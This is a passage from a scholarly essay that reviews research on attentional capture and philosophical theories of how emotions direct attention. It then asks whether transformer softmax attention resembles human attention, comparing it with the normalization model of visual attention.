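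Two years later, Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, proposed that when a target is hard to find, people narrow their attention to a small window. They ignore items outside the window, so those items don't capture attention and don't need to be suppressed. Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023), in *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, replied that in many studies that found no capture, people had processed the display in enough detail to be guided towards the target's shape, which such a narrow window would not allow. According to Lien and Ruthruff (2023), in *Shattering the Attentional Window*, odd colours can fail to capture attention in an easy search and sudden flashes can capture it in a hard one, which is the reverse of what the window account predicts. They think it matters more whether people are looking for anything odd or for something specific.

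Woodman still lists the roles of goals and salience among the field's current debates. The two sides disagree about how capture works and how far people can resist it, but both accept that an irrelevant item sometimes draws attention away from a task, and that the task affects whether it does.

### Do valued and emotional items capture attention?

A red square does not matter to anyone, so it cannot be used to test whether an item can capture attention because it matters. For that, researchers need an item that is significant to the person but not conspicuous.

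Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, created such items with money. They had 26 people search for red or green targets over 1,008 trials. A correct answer usually earned five cents for one of the colours and one cent for the other. In the 480 unpaid test trials that followed, participants looked for the odd shape among six, with instructions to ignore colour. On half the trials one of the other shapes was red or green, but it did not stand out because every shape had a different colour. A control group without the training showed no slowing.

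Responses took 665 milliseconds on average with no such shape present, 673 with the low-reward colour and 681 with the high-reward colour. The 16-millisecond delay with the high-reward colour was tiny but fairly consistent across participants (t(25) = 3.49). Dividing t by the square root of 26 gives a standardised effect of about 0.7, so the average delay was about 0.7 times its standard deviation across participants.

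The effect also lasted. With 24 new participants, 240 training trials at double the pay were enough to produce a delay of 15 milliseconds. Nineteen of them came back 4 to 21 days later, and the high-paid colour still slowed them by 16 milliseconds without further training. In one variant of the task, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, found that a conspicuous distractor slowed people more if its colour had earned them a large reward, but this extra slowing disappeared over several hundred unpaid trials.

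Training rewarded a colour, but it also made people select that colour repeatedly. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* raises the possibility that the repeated selection, rather than the reward, causes the later distraction. Anderson and colleagues had tested ten people who went through the same training for a flat fee, and the colours did not slow them. This result counts against that explanation, although ten people is a small sample for showing that an effect is absent.

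Le Pelley and colleagues report a more direct test in *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention*. The colour of a distractor signalled how much a fast, correct answer would earn, but the target never had that colour, so the task never required people to attend to it. Colours that signalled a high reward still distracted people more than those that signalled a low one.

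Money gives an item value without making it frightening or disgusting, so other researchers have used threatening or gruesome pictures. In *Emotion Drives Attention*, Öhman, Flykt and Esteves (2001) found that people spot a snake or a spider among flowers and mushrooms faster than a flower or a mushroom among snakes and spiders. Participants were looking for the odd picture, so the result suggests that people find threats quickly, which is different from being distracted by them. It is nevertheless often cited as evidence that threats capture attention. Snakes and flowers also look different, so the difference in speed may be partly due to the pictures' visual features rather than to threat.

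Most, Chun and colleagues (2005), in *Attentional Rubbernecking*, studied how emotional pictures capture attention. They showed people a rapid stream of pictures and asked which way the single rotated picture was turned. People missed the rotated picture more often when a violent or gory picture, rather than a neutral one, had appeared about 200 milliseconds before it. The violent and gory pictures were irrelevant to the task and appeared at the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking, so participants could miss the target without moving their eyes.

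### The trouble with the dot-probe task

Much of the research on emotional faces and words relies on the dot-probe task. *Attentional bias in individuals with depression and adverse childhood experiences* describes a version in which two pictures of the same person, for example one sad and one neutral, appear side by side for half a second. A bar then replaces one of the faces, and the participant presses a key to show which side it is on. If she responds faster when the bar replaces the sad face, the researchers infer that she was already attending to that face.

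*Threat-Related Attentional Bias in Anxious and Nonanxious Individuals* (Bar-Haim et al., 2007) combined 172 studies with about 4,000 participants, many of which used this task. Anxious people showed a moderate bias towards threats (a standardised effect of 0.45), while people without anxiety showed none. Emotional capture therefore seems to depend as much on the person as on the picture, at least for the mild threats used in laboratories.

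The dot-probe task can produce very small differences. *Automatic and controlled attentional orienting toward emotional faces* reports an experiment with 64 people, some of whom had Parkinson's disease, in which responses took 569 milliseconds when the target replaced the emotional face and 572 when it did not. Scores are also unstable because each is the difference between two noisy averages. In *Unreliability of the Dot Probe Task*, Schmukle (2005) found that healthy people's scores were so inconsistent, both within a session and between sessions a week apart, that the task could hardly be used to compare individuals.

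A group average can show an effect even when individual scores are unreliable, but the evidence from group averages is also mixed. Puls and Rothermund (2018), in *Attending to Emotional Expressions*, found no evidence that emotional faces automatically capture attention in the dot-probe task. Wirth and Wentura (2020), in *It occurs after all*, did find a bias towards happy faces, though they note that studies with this task usually don't. The bias disappeared when they turned the faces upside down, which suggests that people were responding to the expression rather than to a simple visual feature such as white teeth.

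The evidence for capture is therefore better for gory pictures and for colours that have earned people money than for emotional faces. An emotional expression does not reliably capture the attention of someone who has no particular reason to care about it. Emotion words in a text are even weaker stimuli, and they may not always capture a human reader's attention.

### Three conditions for capture

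Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a measure of capture. *Attentional Capture From Inside vs. Outside the Attentional Focus* asks whether a cueing effect, the delay from a distractor and interference between competing responses all reflect the same process. A test that also has to work for language models should not depend on any one of these measures. The experiments do share a structure, however, which gives three conditions:

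1. A current task sets priorities.
2. The person or system selects an item that the task did not call for, without choosing to.
3. The selection has a measurable cost for the task.

These conditions apply to any attentional capture, including capture by a red square. Capture by an emotion must also meet others, including what Frijda called control precedence.

Condition 1 is needed because the item must take attention away from something. People looking at a photograph without instructions may look first at its brightest part, but this does not distract them from anything. The user's request for a summary gives the language model a task in this sense, as the memo does for the writer at her desk.

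Condition 2 excludes the snake among the flowers, since the participants were looking for the odd picture. It includes the red cue in a search for a red target. Although the cue has the target's colour, the task did not require attending to it, and doing so does not help. To show that people did not choose the item, experimenters tell them to ignore it, or make selecting it useless or even harmful to their performance. A calm clerk's mention of the fire in a summary does not meet the condition.

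The impairment in condition 3 can be a delay, as with the red square, or missed targets, as after a gory picture. The condition is strict and can miss a distraction that ends too quickly to measurably impair performance. A transformer runs the same operations on every text, so the impairment is unlikely to be a delay. It would have to appear in the answers, for example as missing or wrong salary figures in the summary, or as errors in the Stroop test, which researchers have also given to language models.

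## What theories of emotion require of attention

Theorists of emotion disagree about what makes a capture of attention emotional, partly because "emotions capture attention" can express at least three different claims.

The weakest claim theories of emotion make about attention is that emotions usually affect it. Engelsen, for example, holds that they "tend to prompt" attention to value. Hardly anyone denies this, and it allows for emotions that don't change attention. A stronger claim is that emotions are partly made of attentional changes, so that watching a dangerous dog is part of being afraid of it as well as a result of the fear. Other theorists go further and treat attentional capture as necessary for emotion, which implies that a person whose attention has not been captured is not having an emotion.

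Neither of the stronger claims implies the other. Attentional changes could be part of every emotion even if some emotions made attention drift or turn away instead of capturing it. Capture could also be necessary for an emotion without being part of it, as a match may be necessary to light a candle without being part of the flame. The laboratory studies of gory pictures support only the claim that emotions usually affect attention, because a difference between two averages cannot show what an emotion consists of.

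### Theories that leave attention out

In some theories, emotion does not require attention. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. On this view, fear is the experience of a pounding heart, shallow breath and trembling limbs. A frightened person normally also attends to whatever frightened her, but the theory implies that she would be just as afraid if she did not.

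In *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, Scarantino discusses a later version by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that fear is a perception of bodily changes whose function is to occur in response to danger, combined with an inner signal that amounts to "less of this". Scarantino grants that a very strong signal might distract the person and make her act hastily. Distraction would then be a common effect of fear but not part of Prinz's definition.

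Other philosophers define emotions by beliefs and desires. For them, fear of a tiger is the belief that the tiger is dangerous together with the desire to avoid dangerous things. This definition does not mention attention either, and Scarantino argues that it leaves out what makes fear emotional. He imagines twin brothers visiting a circus when a tiger escapes. Matt works in a bank, and his brother is a marine trained not to become afraid. Both believe that the tiger is dangerous, want to get away from it, and run, but only Matt is afraid.

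According to Scarantino, Matt acts with an urgency that the marine lacks and uses less of the available information. People in this state spend little time gathering the information they need, and they are biased in how they process what they gather. Someone who wakes in a burning house may run into the freezing night without a coat, head straight for the worst of the fire, or mistake its crackling for human screams.

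A defender of the belief-desire theory could reply that Matt has a stronger desire to get away. But the marine may want to live just as much, and a strong desire doesn't by itself make anyone forget a coat. The example assumes that a person could share all of Matt's beliefs and desires without being afraid, which the defender might dispute. If we accept that assumption, the difference between the twins must lie in how each man's response to the tiger affects the rest of his thinking. The calm clerk who mentions the fire in his summary of the budget memo resembles the marine.

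### Emotion as interruption and priority

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, treated the mind as a processor that can do only a few things at a time. It can serve several needs by putting them in a queue, but a queue is too slow when a car is coming. The mind therefore needs an interrupt system, which monitors almost continuously for urgent needs and can set aside the current activity when one arises. The need may come from an external danger, a bodily state such as thirst, or a memory that arouses anxiety. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion.

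Simon's account comes close to making attentional capture necessary for emotion. He uses "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given time, so an interruption that installs a new goal also changes what the person attends to. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place his account and their own among the conflict theories, in which emotions accompany interruptions and discrepancies among a person's goals. But Simon says in a footnote that his account probably does not cover intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener may feel during a piece of music, because the bodily arousal does not come from an interruption.

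One of Simon's examples is a novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation and keeps breaking off to watch the road. As she gets better at cycling, the interruptions and the signs of emotion both become rarer. This fits the theory, but a skilled cyclist also has less to fear, which would explain the change equally well.

Simon also thought that emotional interruptions usually help the person. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft stops what he is doing and starts a long and useful sequence of actions. Condition 3 requires that the interruption harm the current task, but that harm may be justified, as it is for the writer if the building really is on fire.

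Anger can last all afternoon, much longer than a brief interruption, and Frijda's concept of control precedence covers this persistence. In his 1986 book *The Emotions*, from which Scarantino quotes, Frijda called the readiness to act in an emotion an action tendency. He gave each tendency an aim, such as getting out of reach in fear or removing an obstruction in anger. Readiness alone is not enough for emotion, since people also tend to scratch their heads when they think hard. Frijda wrote that emotional tendencies "clamor for attention and for execution". They interrupt other activities, persist when something interrupts them, and take over the processing of information.

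Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014), in *Impulsive action*, give the examples of an angry person who keeps making reproaches after the other has apologised, and someone in love who thinks of the same person again and again, even while tying a shoelace. They also cite a 1958 finding that killers in violent marital fights stab their victims more times than knife killers do on average. In a later study, people rated a past emotional incident on features such as persistence, and the higher the sum of these ratings, the more intense they said the emotion had been. Because the same people gave both ratings from memory, the study is better evidence of how people judge intensity than of what causes it.

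Frijda thought there was more to emotion than control precedence. In the interview *Nico Frijda* (Scarantino, 2014), he declined to equate emotions with action tendencies, because the word "emotion" has no agreed definition and refers to a pattern with several components. He regarded action tendencies as the component with the most direct consequences. He also said emotional actions vary considerably in how much precedence they receive.

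Scarantino builds on Frijda's theory and defines emotions as systems for controlling action that prioritize the pursuit of some goals over others. He measures the priority of an action tendency by its Precedence, the extent to which it displaces other activities and other claims on information, and its Preparation, the extent to which the person is actively getting ready to act. Both are highest in someone facing a charging tiger. A speaker who fears a hostile audience before a talk also wants to get away, but less urgently. No sharp threshold of priority separates emotions from other states, so Scarantino accepts that there are borderline cases.

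In Scarantino's theory, priority does not guarantee action either, because there is a second level of control. An employee whose boss has insulted her at a meeting may stay silent to keep her job, even though she wants to answer back. She is still angry, but an observer who looked only at her behaviour would miss it.

For Scarantino, priority is essential to emotion, and changes in attention are one way it shows. This view is close to the claim that emotions consist partly of attentional changes, but weaker than the claim that attentional capture is necessary for emotion, because a state might have enough Preparation to count as an emotion with only modest effects on attention.

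### Emotion as a pattern of attention

Ronald de Sousa gave attention a more central role in emotion. Mitchell (2022), in *Emotion and attention*, quotes his 1987 description of emotions as patterns of salience among objects of attention, lines of inquiry and ways of drawing inferences. "Salience" here has its ordinary, wider meaning. A jealous husband notices a second wine glass by the sink, wonders who used it, and treats an unanswered call as evidence. A husband who isn't jealous may see the same glass and wash it without wondering who used it. On de Sousa's view, this difference in what they notice, ask and infer is at least part of the jealousy. He also claimed that the biological function of emotion is to direct attention.

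Michael Brady makes the strongest claim about attention of any author here. In his 2013 book *Emotional Insight*, he argues that it is essential to emotions that they "capture and consume" attention. Monteleone (2017), in *Attention, Emotion, and Evaluative Understanding*, explains that Brady divides an emotion into two phases. In the capture phase, a fast and rather indiscriminate reaction redirects a person's attention to, for example, an approaching dog, and she appraises it as dangerous. In the consumption phase, her attention stays on the dog and its teeth, and she finds it hard to think about anything else. If both phases are essential, nobody can have an emotion without attentional capture.

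Brady also thinks that people feel a need to justify their emotions, and that the sustained attention of the consumption phase motivates them to search for reasons. If Ella is jealous of Bill's promotion, for example, she may give his higher pay as her reason. If it then turns out that Bill's pay has not gone up, her jealousy has lost its basis. Brady concludes that, by prompting this search, emotions help people understand why things are dangerous, enviable or shameful.

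Monteleone accepts that emotions capture and consume attention, but not that they do so for the sake of understanding. The search for reasons that an emotion prompts can also produce rationalisations. Monteleone's review of *Emotional Insight* gives the example of a driver who nearly causes an accident and becomes angry when another driver honks at him. His anger keeps him focused on the other driver's faults rather than his own.

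Brady also discusses rationalisation. He thinks that people invent reasons because they badly want to understand, and that those who already partly understand the situation no longer feel the need to. Monteleone replies that the understanding then comes partly from outside the emotion. He considers a defence of Brady based on an analogy with belief. The role of belief is to represent facts even though it depends on working eyes and ears, and the role of emotion might similarly be to promote understanding even though it depends on other abilities. Monteleone answers that wanting to understand one's own emotions is an achievement, unlike having normal eyesight. He adds that a fear that leads someone to rationalise can be a typical fear, whereas a belief that results from faulty eyesight is defective as a belief.

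Emotional capture does not have to improve a person's thinking. Jealousy that makes a husband misread an unanswered call is still jealousy, so a test for emotional capture has to count biased processing as well as useful processing.

### Attention that widens, drifts or turns away

Mitchell objects to Brady's account of the consumption phase, arguing that it fits fear but that other emotions affect attention differently after the initial capture. He calls an emotion's characteristic effect on attention its attentional profile, and explains it by what the emotion is useful for. The table lists the main profiles he proposes.

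| Emotion | What it is useful for | What happens to attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Avoiding immediate harm | It narrows and stays on the threat |
| Anxiety about something | Avoiding possible harm | The person watches for threats that may still be indefinite |
| Disgust | Getting away from contaminants | It turns away quickly |
| Happiness | Finding further sources of value | It widens to other good things |
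| Boredom | Finding something more interesting | It drifts |
| Sadness | Coming to terms with a loss | It keeps returning to what the person has lost |
| Admiration | Appreciating why something is excellent | The person explores the object, both in detail and as a whole |
| Anger | Obtaining redress | It narrows to the offender's weaknesses and ways to retaliate |

Brady had already replied to the point about happiness by distinguishing the attention that is part of an emotion from the attention that follows from it. In one of Mitchell's examples, a man chatting with friends reads wonderful news on his phone, and soon the conversation and his plans for the day seem better too. Brady could say that the man's attention to the news is part of his happiness, while his attention to everything else is a consequence of it.

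Mitchell answers that this does not help with disgust or boredom. Someone who looks away from rotten meat is responding to the meat itself, so looking away is part of the disgust. During a boring talk, attention may not settle on anything. The claim that pleasant emotions widen attention and unpleasant ones narrow it does not help either, since disgust and boredom are unpleasant and do not narrow it.

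Some of these profiles have better support than others. Mitchell cites psychological research on fear, disgust and positive moods, but he calls his account of boredom speculative, and much of the rest relies on reflection about ordinary examples. This approach also risks circularity. If we infer from bored people's drifting attention that the function of boredom is to find something more interesting, we cannot then use that function to explain the drifting. Disgust is enough for his argument, however, and the evidence about disgust depends less on his theory.

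The objection does not apply to the capture phase. Mitchell treats initial capture as common to typical emotional experiences and claims that a specific attentional profile is part of each emotion. His examples count against requiring attention to stay fixed on one object, but they do not show that the emotion loses its priority when attention moves. For example, a cook who finds rotten meat in the fridge may look away at once and still be unable to go on making dinner until the meat is out of the house.

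### Do emotions track what matters?

If de Sousa is right that the function of emotion is to direct attention, then plausibly emotions should direct it to whatever is most important. Moonyoung Song defended a view of this kind in 2019, arguing that emotions have the function of tracking what is objectively salient, and that an emotion can therefore be at fault if it draws attention away from something that matters more.

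Vazard, in *Attending With Feeling*, argues that emotions have no such function. A longer abstract with the same title, for a 2026 conference, develops the argument through the case of a bereaved person who goes on grieving while the living people around them need help. Song would say that the grief fails to track what is salient. The abstract objects that the failure may be practical or moral rather than a failure of knowledge, and that the main problem may be a missing emotion, such as concern for the living, rather than the grief itself.

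The paper also rejects a proposal by Peet and Pitcovski (2024), who put the fault in the person's thoughts. On their view, practical reasons increasingly favour attending to other parts of life, so the bereaved should gradually think of the dead less often. The paper's abstract replies that a thought of the dead keeps holding the person's attention because it affects them emotionally. Someone without that sensitivity could have the same thought and move on from it.

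Vazard instead directs criticism at a person's emotional sensibilities, which the abstract describes as hierarchies of concern and care shaped by her history. These sensibilities determine which of many possible objects will move her, and they change slowly.

A defender of Song could reply that frequent errors do not show that emotions lack a tracking function, since a smoke detector has the function of detecting fires even if burnt toast often sets it off. But Vazard's argument does not depend on how often emotions err, and it seems stronger on what explains an emotion than on what emotions are for. Whoever is right about function, an emotion can capture attention without selecting the most important thing in the situation, and what it selects depends on what the person cares about.

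### Contentment, grief and moods

Quiet contentment raises the question of whether emotion requires capture at all. A man sitting contentedly on his porch after dinner has no task, and nothing has interrupted him. In Frijda's terms, he has little readiness to act, and no new goal has taken priority over another. Scarantino treats joy as a general readiness to engage with the world, which fits a child running out into the snow better than it fits this man.

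It is more plausible to call contentment a borderline emotion, as Scarantino's theory would allow, than to deny that it is an emotion. Someone who thinks capture is necessary could deny it by calling contentment a mood or a pleasant feeling. That may be a reasonable use of the words, but it protects the claim by excluding the cases that count against it. Intense emotion can also occur without capture. A listener who sits down to hear a favourite song is already attending to it, so if it moves her to tears, it has not taken her attention away from anything. Simon exempts such cases from his theory in a footnote on music, but Brady's model has no such exemption and would have to account for them.

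Grief is different because it can last for years. Two years after her husband's death, a widow may work all morning without thinking of him, then see a coat like his on a train and be unable to read her book for the next hour. If grief required continuous attentional capture, she would stop grieving whenever she concentrated on her work, which is absurd. Mitchell avoids this problem by discussing only short-lived emotional episodes, and his description of sadness as a repeated return to the loss seems right within an episode.

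Mitchell uses the same point against Scarantino, who describes sadness and grief as tendencies towards inaction, with the very general goal of not relating to the world. Mitchell thinks that grieving people often want to keep or restore a relationship that is no longer possible. This fits the widow on the train better than Scarantino's description, which suits someone who cannot get out of bed. The loss has some form of priority in both cases, though for the widow that priority can go unnoticed for hours and then return. Frijda's theory allows for this, since he said in the interview that states of action readiness can last indefinitely.

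Moods raise a further problem because they often have no particular object. A man who wakes up irritable notices every dripping tap and scraping chair at breakfast, though nothing captured his attention first. Mitchell thinks it plausible that a mood has roughly the same attentional profile as the related emotion. If so, attention can change in an emotional way without an initial capture, and a lasting change in what a person notices is not in itself evidence of capture. Emotions might still require capture, since most theorists separate them from moods.

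Taken strictly, the necessity claim is probably false. Urgent emotions such as fear and anger support it best, and these are also the cases Simon and Brady rely on most. The claim that emotions consist partly of changes in attention is more plausible, because those changes can include attention widening or drifting, though quiet contentment is a difficult case even for this claim.

### Three more conditions

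A capture can be emotional even if not every emotion involves capture. The theories suggest three conditions that distinguish the alarm from the red square, to add to the three that define attentional capture:

4. The item captures attention because it bears on the system's own concerns.
5. The new priority persists and resists rival goals.
6. It reorders other processing, such as memory, thought and readiness to act.

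Condition 4 comes from Frijda, who defines a concern as anything an individual cares about, from survival and attachments to knowing the truth and the well-being of others. Frijda and colleagues write that when an event touches no concern, there is no motive and no change in readiness to act, "in short, no emotion". *Emotional Intentionality (2018)* also treats the involvement of a wider network of concerns as part of what makes an experience emotional. In light of Vazard's argument, the item has to matter to the individual, but it need not be the most important thing around.

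The condition is stricter than it may look, because habit alone, without any present concern, could explain why colours that had once earned people money kept distracting them. To test for a concern, an experimenter would have to change what is at stake while keeping the item the same, as the weekly test does with the writer's alarm.

Condition 5 comes mainly from Frijda's control precedence, and Brady's consumption phase supports it for emotions like fear. It does not follow from Simon's theory, because an interruption can end as soon as the person has dealt with the urgent need. Because of Mitchell's examples, the condition requires a lasting priority rather than a fixed gaze, so the cook who looks away from the meat can meet it. The priority can also be overridden, so the insulted employee who keeps quiet meets the condition if she has to make an effort to follow the rest of the meeting.

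Condition 6 comes from de Sousa's patterns of inquiry and inference and from Scarantino's account of how a prioritised goal affects memory, judgement and preparation for action. It requires effects like the jealous husband's interpretation of an unanswered call. A distraction that only slows someone by a few milliseconds does not meet it. Goldenberg and Gross apply a similar standard to language models.

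No single theory has to require all six conditions. Frijda's comes closest to requiring them all, while James's requires none, since he defines emotion by bodily feeling. The conditions test for emotional capture, not for emotion in general, so the man on the porch may be content even though he would fail several of them.

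## Whether the two uses of "attention" share a meaning

The six conditions describe the capture of psychological attention, whereas transformers use softmax attention. Some researchers who have compared the two think the shared word is almost a coincidence, while others see a single idea behind both uses.

### A borrowed word

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, take the most sceptical position. They call the word "a case of polysemy, if not of homonymy". A polysemous word has several remotely related meanings, as "table" can mean furniture or rows and columns of data. Homonyms are separate words that happen to look or sound alike, such as a river bank and a savings bank. They write that attention in psychology covers the processes that prioritise the signals relevant to guiding behaviour in the current context, while in machine learning it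 is a way of calculating weights for words. They consider the differences profound and the similarities "superficial and negligible".

One worry is that a borrowed term brings its old associations with it. When engineers speak of "machine learning", people start to wonder whether machines learn as animals do, and may accept similarities without examining them. Psychologists have also borrowed "capacity", "channel" and "filtering" from computing and information theory, so a definition of human attention in those terms will fit computers rather easily.

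The two uses of "attention" seem related in meaning, unlike the river and financial senses of "bank", because Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the word as an intuitive description of what the weights in their translation model did.

Floridi and Nobre end with the example of horsepower. James Watt measured the work of draft horses and defined one horsepower as lifting 550 pounds by one foot in a second. Engineers still use the unit, and nobody looks for a horse's biological features in an engine. Floridi and Nobre hope people will one day stop looking for psychological properties in computers too. But the example can also support looking for them. Watt's unit was useful because horses and engines did the same work, so a mine owner could ask whether an engine would replace ten horses and get a definite answer. If attention does a particular job in people, we can likewise ask whether anything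 in a transformer does that job.

### What job does attention do in people?

Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) doubt that attention has a single job in *No One Knows What Attention Is*. Textbooks use the word for picking out one event, searching for a target, doing two tasks at once, controlling eye movements and staying alert, among other things. One set of mechanisms is unlikely to be responsible for all of them. Psychologists also use "attention" both for what they want to explain and for the explanation, so saying that the writer noticed the alarm because her attentional system responded to it explains very little. Hommel and colleagues would drop the word as a name for a system and study particular selection processes instead.

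They trace some of these processes to the midbrain of early vertebrates, which had separate circuits for avoidance and approach. The avoidance circuit can average its responses, because the average of two escape directions still leads away from both threats. Averaging does not work for approach, because a fish that swims towards the midpoint between two pieces of food reaches neither, so the approach circuit has to select one. On this account, selection arose because animals have to act, and did not require a dedicated attention system.

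A softmax attention head computes a weighted average, so even when "budget" has a weight of 0.61, the output also includes contributions from "fire" and "the". A single option has to be chosen only when the software picks the next token, because a language model cannot write a blend of "salaries" and "fire". If selection for action happens anywhere in the system, it happens at that step at least as much as in the heads.

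Wu (2024) is more optimistic about the human concept, arguing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on attention that psychologists' experiments share the idea that a subject selects a target in order to respond to it. In a visual search, for example, the participant selects a shape to report it. Wu does not count every selective process as attention. The light-sensitive cells of the retina respond to some wavelengths and not others, but this is not attention. A transformer head that gives most of its weight to the names of aunts may be no closer to attention than those cells.

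On Wu's account, the whole subject attends, so we should ask about the whole model rather than one head. A language model uses the salary figures to produce its summary, but Wu's definition does not settle whether that makes it a subject whose mind selects them. Wu also distinguishes the claim that attention is a certain mechanism from the claim that the mechanism implements attention. Softmax attention might help to implement something like psychological attention without being the same thing.

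Other theorists dispute Wu's account. Buehler argues in *Seeing Circles* that cognitive science allows that people can select something for a task without attending to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader proposal by Sebastian Watzl, that attention is the process that orders a mind's priorities, whatever the ordering is for. A transformer has a separate ordering of tokens for every query in every head, and no component obviously combines these orderings into one. That is a problem for any comparison with the writer's fear, which put a single concern ahead of everything else she was doing.

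Some definitions exclude machines from the start. *What is attention?* (Yu, Krauzlis and colleagues, 2021) defines attention as a set of "evolved brain processes" that leads to effective selection of behaviour. This may suit neuroscientists, who study brains, but it would settle whether transformers have attention before anyone had examined one.

### Is anything scarce in a transformer?

Lindsay finds a common core in the many uses of "attention", which she defines as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". Her definition does not mention brains or minds, so it can apply to a transformer if the transformer has a limited resource and something controls it.

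Zhao and colleagues compare people and transformers one function at a time. They count the first two rows of this table as similarities and the other three as differences.

| Function | People | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | They can follow one conversation at a noisy party | Softmax gives some tokens more weight and others less |
| Use of context | They recognise a loaf of bread faster in a kitchen than on a beach | Each token's vector takes in information from other tokens |
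| Limited capacity | Half the viewers who were counting basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla suit | The network processes all the tokens in parallel |
| Sources of control | Both goals and striking events direct attention | Training and the input determine the weights |
| Intention | They can decide to ignore a distraction | The weights involve no intentions |

The attention weights must add up to one, but this limits them only in the way that percentages in a recipe are limited. Adding flour lowers the percentage of sugar, even if there is plenty of sugar in the cupboard. Lindsay's reason for using a softmax is that attention is limited, so the weights have to express relative importance. However, every head has a full unit of weight to distribute for every query, whatever the other heads do, and a weight of 0.62 takes no more computation than a weight of 0.03.

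Designers can remove the limit. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) compares softmax attention with a variant that uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive scores unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With that variant, adding a fifth token with a score of 3 would leave the weight of "budget" at 2. The drawback is that the output grows with the input, so repeating the same text doubles the output, whereas an average would stay the same.

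The space in the vectors is a better candidate. With the first transformer's dimensions, a 400-token memo takes up 400 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 204,800 numbers per layer. One head can add information from all 400 vectors to the last position, but only through a blend of 64 numbers. Information about the salaries and the fire has to share those 64 numbers, so some of it may be lost. Researchers would have to measure how much a particular model loses. Lindsay describes a similar bottleneck in the earlier translation systems.

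Zhao and colleagues write that transformers, given enough computing power, can process all parts of an input regardless of its size or complexity. They overlook the fixed size of the vectors, but they are right that a transformer's limit is unlike a human one. The next forward pass can use the vectors for the whole memo again, whereas the writer who missed her colleague's question has no such record to go back to.

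Attention may not require a human kind of bottleneck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a competition can select one winner no matter how many competitors there are or how capable they are. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser and his collaborators trained people to do two demanding tasks at once with little interference, which suggests that some apparent limits on attention are limits on what one body can do. So a transformer's parallel processing doesn't by itself rule out something like attention.

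### What controls the weights

The weights are flexible, since the network computes them afresh for each text, but it is less clear that anything controls them. Lindsay attributes the control of human attention to executive systems that combine current input with goals and past knowledge. She sees no obvious equivalent in how a transformer relates the words of a sentence to one another, which she thinks has more to do with representing the sentence well than with selecting what a task needs. The closest psychological counterpart she finds is priming, as when people recognise "doctor" more quickly after reading "hospital" than after "school".

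Her description fits the half of the first transformer that encoded the source sentence, because that half received no input from the half that wrote the translation. In a current language model, the user's request is part of the text. A request that comes before the memo can affect the vector of every token in the memo, and one that comes afterwards can still affect the queries from then on. A goal can therefore influence the attention weights even though no separate component represents it.

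*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that tasks have this influence. The study compared people's eye movements with the attention maps of models that describe images. In one task the description covered the general scene, and in the other it covered where someone's attention was directed. The similarity between the two tasks was 0.66 for people's eye movements and about 0.35 for the maps of two models that used transformers to write the descriptions. Two models with an older, recurrent design scored about 0.75 and 0.77. Changing the task therefore altered the transformers' maps more than where people looked. However, the maps show only attention weights, not how those weights influenced the answer.

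*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) similarly describes an "attention budget" that the prompt shifts away from signals outside the task. "Budget" is a metaphor here. Asking a model to summarize the salaries may make it less likely to mention the fire, but this doesn't show that the model had a fixed supply of anything to divide between them.

Training, the user's request and the rest of the text all influence the weights, but a transformer has no obvious counterpart to the interrupt system that Simon proposed for urgent needs. Some other machines fit Lindsay's definition better. She describes a 2014 network that receives only a small patch of an image in sharp detail and learns to select which patch it receives next. It saves computation by not processing the whole image.

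### Softmax beside a model of visual attention

The closest mathematical relative of softmax attention in neuroscience is probably the normalization model of attention, which John Reynolds and David Heeger published in 2009. Lindsay cites it for the view that visual attention acts on brain circuits in which neurons' responses are divided by the activity of their neighbours. Here is the softmax again, followed by a simplified version of their formula:

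aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Rⱼ = AⱼEⱼ / (σ + Σₘ wⱼₘ AₘEₘ)

Rⱼ is the response of neuron j, and Eⱼ is how strongly the stimulus drives it. Aⱼ is the effect of attention, which is greater than 1 if the animal attends to what neuron j responds to and 1 otherwise. The number wⱼₘ determines how much neuron m suppresses neuron j, and σ is a positive constant.

Both formulas divide the strength of one item by a total that includes the others. Adding a number b to a token's score also multiplies the score's exponential by exp(b), so the addition works just like the factor A. The table shows this with "budget", "fire", "the" and the comma from the earlier example. For the normalization model, the drives E are the exponentials of the tokens' scores, every w is 1 and σ is 5.

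| Case | Softmax: budget | Softmax: fire | Normalization: budget | Normalization: fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| "Fire" four times stronger | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| All four items ten times weaker | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Making "fire" four times stronger, by adding about 1.39 to its score or setting its A to 4, raises "fire" and lowers "budget" in both models. When everything becomes ten times weaker, the neurons barely respond, as a visual system can to a faint scene, because σ now makes up most of the total. The softmax weights stay the same and still sum to 1.

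The numbers also have different uses. Rⱼ is the neuron's own response, and Lindsay reports that attention commonly raises firing rates by 20% to 30%. An attention weight does not change the token's own vector.

In the normalization model, attention is the factor A, and the division takes place whether or not the animal is attending to anything. The division is the clearest similarity between softmax and the model, so the resemblance doesn't show that softmax is a kind of attention. It does raise the more precise question of whether anything in a transformer plays the role of A. If a line about a fire raised the scores of everything related to danger, in many heads and for many later queries, that would be a much closer parallel to attention than the softmax formula is.

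### Two arguments that rely on the word

The shared word makes it easy to argue that transformers already have part of what an emotion needs:

1. An emotion requires something to capture attention.
2. Transformers have attention.
3. So something can capture a transformer's attention, as an emotion requires.

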